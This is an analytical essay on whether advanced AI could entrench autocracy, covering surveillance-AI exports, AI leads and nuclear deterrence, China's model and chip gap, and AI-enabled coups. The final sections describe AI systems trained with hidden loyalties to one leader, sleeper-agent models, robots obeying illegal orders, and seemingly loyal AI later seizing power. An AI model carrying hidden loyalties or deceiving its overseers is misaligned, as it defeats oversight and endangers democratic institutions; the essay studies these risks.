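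### Exports and other kinds of government

Other governments can buy much of this technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Mature democracies signed more import deals on average (18.2 per country, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies). But China supplied about 26% of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 9% of those in mature democracies.

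Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and these purchases tended to coincide with a weakening of their institutions. They did not buy more of other advanced technologies from China in those years, which suggests that they wanted the surveillance systems for political control. The study did not measure whether the systems reduced protest, and The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), an interview about Pei's book of that name, gives a reason to doubt that they would. Chinese equipment would improve an authoritarian government's surveillance, but would not by itself supply the party organisation that makes China's system so formidable. Carrozza and colleagues worry more about these buyers than about China, because ready-made systems let a government that is just becoming authoritarian skip decades of work.

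*From Democracies to Autocracies* follows six AI systems from conception to current use, in China, Russia, Israel, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. It found similar dangers under different kinds of government, with less variation between regimes than expected.

The technology often began with an ordinary purpose or had weak human checks. Moscow introduced its Sfera system to let metro passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests, and police also arrested past protesters before public holidays. Israel's Lavender system recommended targets in Gaza with an error rate of about 10%. The military said analysts verified the targets, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male.

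The study looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research, so these cases don't rule out that the type of government matters. Amsterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, and the city scrapped it after audits found the bias. It is the only one of the six that officials are confirmed to have dismantled.

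### Which limits would better AI remove?

Much of the work Pei describes is reading reports, listening to gossip and deciding what to pass on. He says combining the information from grid attendants is very difficult. Language models are good at this. They could also monitor the whole population instead of 1% of it, which would ease his worry about a growing watch list. Better AI would help less with predicting protests by people who don't yet know they will protest.

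However, a regime may not need to predict a protest if it can respond fast enough. When demonstrations against the lockdowns broke out on a Saturday in November 2022, officials in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing. Pei thinks the first 24 hours are crucial, because copycat protests follow if the police do not act. An AI system that detected crowds forming and sent police at once could remove much of that delay, if leaders were willing to let it act without their approval.

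None of these studies tests whether machines could replace the people who use force. Repression still depended on police in Chongqing, camp guards in Xinjiang and gunmen in Iran carrying out their orders, which they did. The studies also don't measure whether AI makes a regime last longer. A one-quarter reduction in weather-driven unrest is a real benefit to a government, but it comes from a tool that helps police recognise faces, so it provides very little evidence about a government whose police are themselves AI systems.

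## How could a lead in AI become power over other countries?

An autocracy with better policing at home still has foreign rivals, so the argument also depends on the best AI giving it power over other states. Writers have proposed several ways this could happen, and all of them require the leading state to build much more than a model.

Jacob Stokes sets out a framework in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on US-China competition from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and describes five mechanisms through which it could change the balance of power:

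1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. the political effects that follow.

A country can lose power through these mechanisms as well as gain it, most obviously if its own AI escapes its control. Stokes concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would not lead to dominance.

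### What the leader would have to build

The broadest route is faster research in every field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI contributes as much cognitive labour as people do, a century of progress might take a decade. A one-year lead in AI would then equal about ten years of research at the ordinary pace.

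Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead in military technology could mean. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. If research ran at ten times the normal pace, a country could open a gap that large with a head start of two or three years.

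But research also needs laboratories, prototypes and test ranges. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer simulation will speed up far more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Much weapons research depends on such experiments. Armed forces then have to learn to use what the researchers invent. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) that a military that cannot absorb AI is like someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Their paper, *AI and International Security*, comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in governments adopting AI faster.

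A second route is for the country leading in AI to grow its economy much faster than its rivals grow theirs. If the American economy had grown half as fast between 1950 and 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. To grow that way, the leading country would need chips, power stations, mines and factories, and eventually robots to work in them.

A cyberattack looks cheaper, but besides a capable model, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target's networks and a way in that the defenders have not found. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the attacker also needs forces ready to exploit the confusion before engineers repair the damage. He adds that if both sides have AI that is good at hacking, neither can be sure its own systems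 will work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

Autonomous weapons need an industry to produce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that ten billion beetle-sized drones, more than one for every person alive, would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Storing them would be easier than mining the minerals, making ten billion motors and batteries, and getting the drones to the battlefield. It is also unclear whether drones favour conquest. They helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground.

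The last route is to make other countries dependent on the leader's AI. If their banks, hospitals and ministries ran on its models, the leader could threaten to cut off access or quietly shape what the models told people. The leader would need enough datacentres to serve much of the world, and customers with no good alternative. Stokes recommends that the United States limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries something better. Countries would be less dependent if they used open-weight models, since they could keep running a downloaded model whatever the developer did.

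### When does a lead last?

Technological leads usually fade as others copy the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead in AI would grow instead. In the simplest version, *x* is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and *z* is its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the head start is over, the two change as follows:

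change in *x* = β*z* − *ax*

change in *z* = ρ*x* − *bz*

Here β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. The follower closes the two gaps at rates *a* and *b*. If both rates are positive, the lead grows by itself when βρ is greater than *ab* and fades otherwise.

Suppose the follower closes each gap at 20% a year, so *ab* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the lead disappears. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually widen by about 10% a year. In this model, the size of the original lead affects how far ahead the leader gets, but not whether the lead lasts.

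Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with input values drawn at random from wide ranges. When the leader had a 12-month head start, its income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 57% of runs if investment adjusted quickly, and in 46% if it adjusted slowly. The lead faded in about a fifth of runs, whether the head start was three months or two years.

These figures are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, *a* was negative, meaning that a lead in AI directly produced a bigger lead, without help from wider use. The range Sytsma chose for *a* makes it negative in over 60% of all runs. So the simulations mostly show what follows if a lead grows this way, and provide little evidence about whether it will. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control.

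*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes ways a leader in AI could keep its lead without continuing to grow faster than others. It could grab unclaimed resources, file patents on an enormous scale, or use its temporary influence to write international rules in its own favour.

The number of countries and companies that develop the technology matters too. Another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, outlines eight possible futures. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them, none of which ends in a world dictatorship. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

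### A year's lead against a nuclear-armed rival

Even a country 100 times richer than its rival might be unable to conquer it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet still cannot make it do things it strongly opposes. North Korea has nuclear weapons, which it might use if an invasion threatened the regime.

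Suppose an autocracy is one year ahead in AI and wants to dominate a major nuclear power. The rival's safety depends on its *second strike*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To remove that ability, the autocracy would have to destroy almost all the rival's weapons at once, stop the order to fire them, or shoot down the surviving missiles after launch.

**Submarines** are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says satellites with lasers might also detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He thinks only underwater drones could follow them continuously. The leading country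 would therefore need many satellites and a huge fleet of drones, some of them in waters the rival defends. The rival could jam the sensors, or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

The attacker also has to find every submarine. If ten are at sea and it has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each one, there is still a 10% chance that at least one survives. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

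**Mobile launchers**, trucks that carry nuclear missiles, are more vulnerable to AI. Satellites and spies already collect more data than human analysts can read, and searching it for trucks is the kind of pattern recognition that AI does well. But the rival can counter this cheaply by building decoys, hanging netting over roads, driving the trucks faster or moving them when it is cloudy.

Russia and China have such launchers, but the United States does not, so China would not face this problem if it attacked America. It would face a harder one at sea, because American submarines sail straight into the open ocean from two coasts. China has only about 600 warheads, too few to bombard large areas of water where a submarine might be.

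**Command systems** detect an attack and transmit the order to retaliate. The American network has over 150 parts, including satellites, aircraft and radars, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI hackers might blind the sensors or delay the order. Lawfare notes that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that send launch orders might be vulnerable. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking war. Even a completely successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

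The attacker could use missile defence against whatever was left. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. Missile defence also would not stop a bomb the rival had smuggled into a port.

Most of this equipment would take longer than a year to build. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years, which the post calls generous. The rival would see the satellites going up and could respond before they were ready. But it might not notice if AI suddenly made much better use of intelligence the leader was already collecting. Winter-Levy considers this one way a dangerous window could open.

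### What the experts think

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike, because thousands of steps would all have to work the first time. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, mostly agree, but say that very rapid AI progress could change this. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaches a similar conclusion even for superintelligent AI, and suggests that dozens of warheads might survive such a strike.

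Pimpale disagrees, mainly because of costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI does most of the engineering and an interceptor costs only $100,000, the advantage reverses. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. Aschenbrenner goes much further and expects a lead of a couple of years to bring complete dominance, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and tiny drones sabotaging the weapons on the ground.

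Pimpale is right that cost is a large part of what protects nuclear forces today. But his figure is a forecast, and a rival can hang up netting or build decoys without equally good AI. A one-year lead therefore looks too short to disarm an alert major nuclear power. A lead of several years, combined with much cheaper manufacturing, could be enough against a rival with little AI of its own. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but that Russia and the smaller nuclear powers will probably become vulnerable eventually.

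A ruler might also attack without being certain of success. American policymakers have long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, while many academics think even a few surviving warheads would deter anyone. According to the forum post, an authoritarian government may have fewer qualms about such losses than a democratic one. But by attacking, it would risk its own survival on an untested plan.

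### A lead in what?

People who warn about a Chinese lead often don't say what China would lead in. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes this complaint about a later essay by Amodei, which claims that a lead would enable projects associated with the CCP to "militarily dominate democracies". One country could have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots, better cyber defences or more AI in its factories. Bauschard asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will last beyond the next model release.

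The nuclear case shows why Bauschard is right to ask what the leading AI is better at. An AI that is better at finding submarines threatens the balance of power, while one that is better at writing software does so only if the software helps with a task like that. Aschenbrenner would reply that a superintelligent system would be better at everything, so nobody needs to name the capability in advance. That is a reasonable answer if the lead is very large, but if similar models are only a few months apart, Bauschard's questions have to be answered first.

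He also argues that national power depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances as much as on models. This weakens the claim that whoever has the best model wins, but it is not reassuring about China, the world's largest manufacturer. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States had. If industry matters more than the model, an autocracy could come second in AI and still gain the most from it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology.

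### Does Beijing want to dominate the world?

The CCP's repression at home does not prove that it wants to rule other countries. Aschenbrenner says he does not know the party's intentions. Much of his evidence, such as the camps in Xinjiang and mass surveillance, concerns people the party already governs, but he also cites its threats against Taiwan and its wish for a world order centred on China.

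Scholars disagree about how far China's ambitions reach. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that Beijing has spent decades trying to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan studied thousands of Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches for *What Does China Want?* (2025) and concluded nearly the opposite. They think the government cares mainly about its own stability, its borders and its foreign trade. Official speeches are weak evidence about secret ambitions, but even the ambitions Doshi describes fall far short of governing the world. Stokes also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the party is not planning to use it to conquer the world.

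But a country's aims can change when it becomes much stronger. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s to conquer anyone, but it was a democracy whose leaders worried about what the public would accept. Caplan's dilemma also gives a totalitarian regime a defensive reason to weaken its freer rivals.

A country that leads in AI might gain power over others without conquering them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leading country that makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, while it sabotages its rival's industry in ways that are hard to trace. This is dangerous for the leading country because nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear war. It could also outgrow its rivals and wait. The Soviet Union collapsed without being invaded, partly because of the cost of competing with a richer country.

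Economic pressure can work even on a nuclear power if the issue is not vital. In October 2025 China announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a new rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its limits in return. A country that controlled the AI systems its rivals relied on might win many similar concessions, but it would be much less likely to make its rivals change their form of government.

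Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no ally willing to use its own to defend them. An autocracy with a large lead in drones, cyberattack and industry could coerce or invade these countries without having to find and destroy nuclear-armed submarines. Taiwan is the most obvious target, because Beijing claims it and the United States has not promised to defend it. Even if Kang and his co-authors are right that China's aims are limited, those aims include ruling Taiwan's 23 million people.

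## How close are autocracies to the frontier?

China is the only autocracy whose companies build models near the frontier. In December 2026 its best public models were probably three to nine months behind the best American ones, and it was much further behind in chips. Russia and the Gulf monarchies depend on other countries for chips and for many of their models.

### Models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took a model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, then found the first day the public could use a closed model with at least that score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable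 5.2, had 368 points.

A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It would have been 52 days if Raschka had counted from 23 October, when developers could already pay to use the model, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Gaps measured in points are just as unstable. On 23 October, Kimi was three points behind the leader on a related index. By early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind, because American companies had since released stronger models.

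Tests of particular skills tend to show longer lags. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that open-weight models were four months behind on general ability, on average, in the first part of 2026. It also reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The cybersecurity lag matters more to the argument about dominance than the overall one, because breaking into a rival's networks is one of the ways a lead could become power.

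Some of the apparent closeness may come from training on the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

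All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They roughly measure China's position because its companies publish the weights of most of their best models, and because Raschka found that the best American open-weight model was about three months behind Kimi. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average, according to TIME. The figures also leave out unreleased models, so a laboratory that waits longer before releasing its models looks further behind than it is.

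### What is a few months worth?

One way to picture a lead is by how much AI improves in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' *time horizons* in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a lead of *m* months corresponds to a horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

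| Lead | Leader's horizon divided by follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 100 | 16 minutes |

A country with a six-month lead is not 3.2 times as powerful. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so we can infer little about other skills from the ratio of time horizons. Even within software, the ratio matters only when a useful task falls between the follower's horizon and the leader's. If breaking into a network takes a skilled person ten hours, a follower three months behind has a reasonable chance of doing it too. If it takes 20 hours, the leader has an advantage for a few months.

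The result also depends heavily on the rate of progress. With the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in 2025, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8 instead of 3.2. If AI began to automate AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, a three-month lead would give a ratio of 8. Amodei's feedback loop matters so much because a gap that makes little difference today could become important if progress became much faster before the follower caught up.

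### Chips

Nobody outside China can count its AI chips directly, so researchers estimate them. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of China's largest AI datacentres. AI servers produce a lot of heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can use. Cottier and Bye combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site runs about 113,000 Huawei chips. These have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI datacentre in the world.

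The estimate for Horinger has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. Cottier and Bye had to assume which chips are in the buildings and how long after sale Huawei installed them. They also think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. But the gap will not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

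The gap in chip production is even larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power Huawei produces is about 4% of Nvidia's. The longer report from Epoch AI gives a maximum of 6%.

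The gap is probably larger in practice than on paper, because Huawei's software is weaker. When DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia. Memory is an even tighter limit. About a third of the chips Huawei will make this year rely on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

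The Council on Foreign Relations is even more pessimistic about Huawei, arguing that if it made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which a hundredfold increase would give Huawei the equivalent of 88 million H100s a year, nearly as many as Nvidia may make in 2028.

China is less far behind in total compute, because it also has Nvidia chips and chips from Huawei's domestic competitors. Estimates of the American advantage range from five to one (the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group) to nine to one (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Parrack argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in models, because a country with more compute can run more AI researchers,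 experiments and AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

### Why are the models closer than the chips?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. If only compute mattered, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would be about 19 months behind, and one with a fifth would be about 14 months behind. A large gap in chips therefore corresponds to a much smaller gap in time. China's models are closer than this calculation suggests, so something besides compute must be helping.

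**Talent and published research** are the best documented explanation. China produces more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, according to IFP, although Wang points out that many Chinese AI researchers move to America for pay and compute. Chinese companies also publish much of what they learn. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, says this openness helps Chinese laboratories build on one another's work. Some of that work makes models cheaper to run. A *sparse* model, for example, contains many specialised parts but uses only a few for each word.

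**Rented chips** are also well documented. A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a foreign datacentre without bringing them into China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that renting gives China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, China is renting more compute abroad than Huawei will produce all year. The 2027 forecast is less certain because Washington moved in November to restrict such rentals, along with smuggling and distillation, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

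**Smuggling** happens, but nobody knows how much. In October 2025 a Texas businessman pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, which is tiny compared with the rentals. Larger cases remain allegations. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, describes an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked at whether its chips reached China, which the company denies.

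**Distillation** is the most disputed explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to know whether this happened, but it is an interested party. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

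Moonshot says that its earlier model, Kimi K3, improved because of original design work. She Zongming's Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) adds that K3.1 Pro was better still, even though Anthropic had by then strengthened its defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on copying, but the company could have used outputs it had collected earlier or outputs from other companies' models. The commentary also notes that distillation is a way to follow other developers rather than to lead them.

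### Could China take the lead?

China might catch up by concentrating its compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek has barely 1%. If America has five times as much compute as China, China has at most a sixth of the world's total. If the Chinese government forced its companies to pool all of it, it could run a project with about as much compute as Google has. If the ratio is nine to one, China has at most a tenth, about as much as OpenAI.

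In practice the pooled project would be smaller, because the chips are in many places, some abroad, and come from several makers with different software. Chinese companies would also have to stop using them for everything else. Pooling could still give one Chinese laboratory far more compute than any has now, and this is the most plausible way for China to take the lead while it is short of chips. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips.

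In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% at most. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories are short of compute because of a lack of capital as well as export controls. Futurism, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that private investment in AI last year reached $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out state funding.

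Even Anthropic, in the worse of its two published scenarios for 2028, describes the CCP as only competitive near the frontier. In the better one, democracies are well ahead. Being competitive would be enough to strengthen the party at home, but it falls far short of the decisive strategic advantage that the global version of the argument requires.

### Electricity, robots and everyday use

JPMorganChase describes America as betting on having the most capable models and China as betting on using AI widely, especially in machines and factories. If Bauschard is right that industry matters as much as the model, China may already be ahead in some important respects.

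China's clearest advantage is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how new power stations could help it narrow the gap in AI. Cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips, because a company can run more of them. But it can't make up for a shortage of chips, and chip production is the main limit for now.

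China also has a large lead in industrial robots. It installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. Most of these robots do fixed, repetitive jobs and contain nothing like frontier AI. But the factories and suppliers behind them would help a country build drones, or robots that could replace human workers.

The evidence about adoption is weaker. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and public services, but official plans do not show how much people use it. Abroad, Chinese models have spread quickly because they are cheap and anyone can download them. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips help these models spread, so Chinese companies can reach foreign customers without supplying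 the hardware. This gives Beijing some influence over what the models will discuss, but little power to cut off other countries' access to them.

### Russia

Russia has no model near the frontier. Its largest technology companies, Sber and Yandex, build Russian-language models, and T-Bank built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's Qwen. Tortoise Media's 2024 index of national AI strength ranked Russia 31st out of 83 countries. Nvidia stopped operating in Russia in 2022, sanctions block legal imports of advanced chips, and many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine. At the start of 2025, Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI.

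However, Russia can download Kimi K3.1 Pro like anyone else, so its security services have access to models only a few months behind the frontier, even though Russia could not have built them. It is limited more by the number of copies it can run. A few thousand smuggled chips could analyse the messages of people on a watch list, but constantly monitoring 140 million people would take far more. Russia could use these tools to become more repressive, but a state that depends on Chinese models is very unlikely to use AI to dominate China or the United States.

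### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and access to American chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. By Cottier and Bye's conversion, one of these chips equals about 2.5 H100s, so each company's allowance is about 87,500 H100s, slightly more than the whole Horinger site. American and Emirati companies have also planned a one-gigawatt datacentre in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a user.

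The Gulf states' own models are weaker. The Emirates' K2 Think, which a university and G42 released in 2025, was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Gulf funds have also invested in frontier companies, with Abu Dhabi's MGX buying shares in OpenAI and the Qatar Investment Authority buying shares in Anthropic. A minority stake does not give a government a model's weights or control over how the model behaves.

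Amodei worries that these countries could seize the datacentres on their soil. The two allowances together come to about 15% of Colossus 2, which is enough to run a great many copies of a good model but not enough to overtake the leading American companies. A government that seized the datacentres might not get the best models, unless they were already on the machines and it could break the encryption. It would also lose access to new chips and spare parts, and would put American military protection at risk. A Gulf ruler who wanted AI to watch his own citizens would have no reason to take these risks, because he could run an open-weight model on chips his country had bought legally.

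## Could a democracy become the autocracy?

The United States has the best models and several times as much compute as China. Most of the frontier AI that a would-be autocrat could use is therefore in the United States, and some people object that warnings about Beijing focus on the wrong country. They think the worst danger is that the United States stops being a democracy while it still leads in AI.

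### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

A coup normally needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to run the country afterwards and a population that keeps working. Rose Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and one likely reason is that too many of these people would refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, seize and hold power without them. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three routes to such a coup.

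**AI workers loyal to one leader** would remove the need to win over soldiers and civil servants. In one imagined scenario, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, so the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without specifying which takes priority. Nobody needs to be planning a coup. But if he later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out, whereas Marcos's marines would not fire on the crowd in Manila. He would not have to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces stayed out. Afterwards he could use machines to replace striking workers, and then his own allies.

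Inspection would not reveal **hidden loyalties**. A chief executive could order a company's AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, until loyal models ran military systems. If human engineers did this work, he would need accomplices, any of whom could go to the press. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. This shows that hidden goals are possible, but not that they would survive several generations of training and an army's tests.

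**Exclusive access** to the strongest models would remove the protection that comes from rivals having similar abilities. If only a few officials or executives could use them, perhaps on security grounds, those people would have better help with strategy, hacking and weapons design than the courts, the opposition and the press. They could also keep large projects secret more easily. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a weapons programme staffed by AI would have almost nobody who could leak it. They might also use the best AI to plant hidden loyalties that nobody else's AI could find.

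All of this requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it. Armies still consist mostly of people, so nobody could stage a fully automated coup today. Exclusive access is the closest to reality, since companies already use some models they have not released, but a group with that access would still need someone to carry out its plans.

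The plotters would not need to have solved alignment. Forethought points out that they might take power with AI systems that only seemed loyal, and later lose it to those systems.

### Losing power without a coup

Checks could also weaken while elections continue. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work harder, pay more taxes and rebel less. Hadshar argues that automation could remove this reason. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, politicians would depend on those companies more than on voters.

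Her fictional example starts in 2029, when an American company automates AI research. Fearing China, the government puts all American AI development under one secret council, and the company takes three of the council's nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and people's personal AI advisers, which the merging companies built, defend the deal. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

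Oil states offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia's government relies largely on oil revenue and does not hold free national elections. Norway also became rich from oil, but its democracy was already well established and survived. Income that does not depend on citizens therefore need not destroy a democracy. However, AI could also replace workers and advise voters, which oil did not do in Norway, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

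Competition could counteract this by giving the public cheap access to excellent AI, which voters could use to understand what their government was doing. But an ambitious president might not wait for economic change. Forethought describes a scenario in which the executive deliberately and gradually fills the government with loyal AI and uses it to watch, censor and target opponents, until a final seizure of power meets little resistance.

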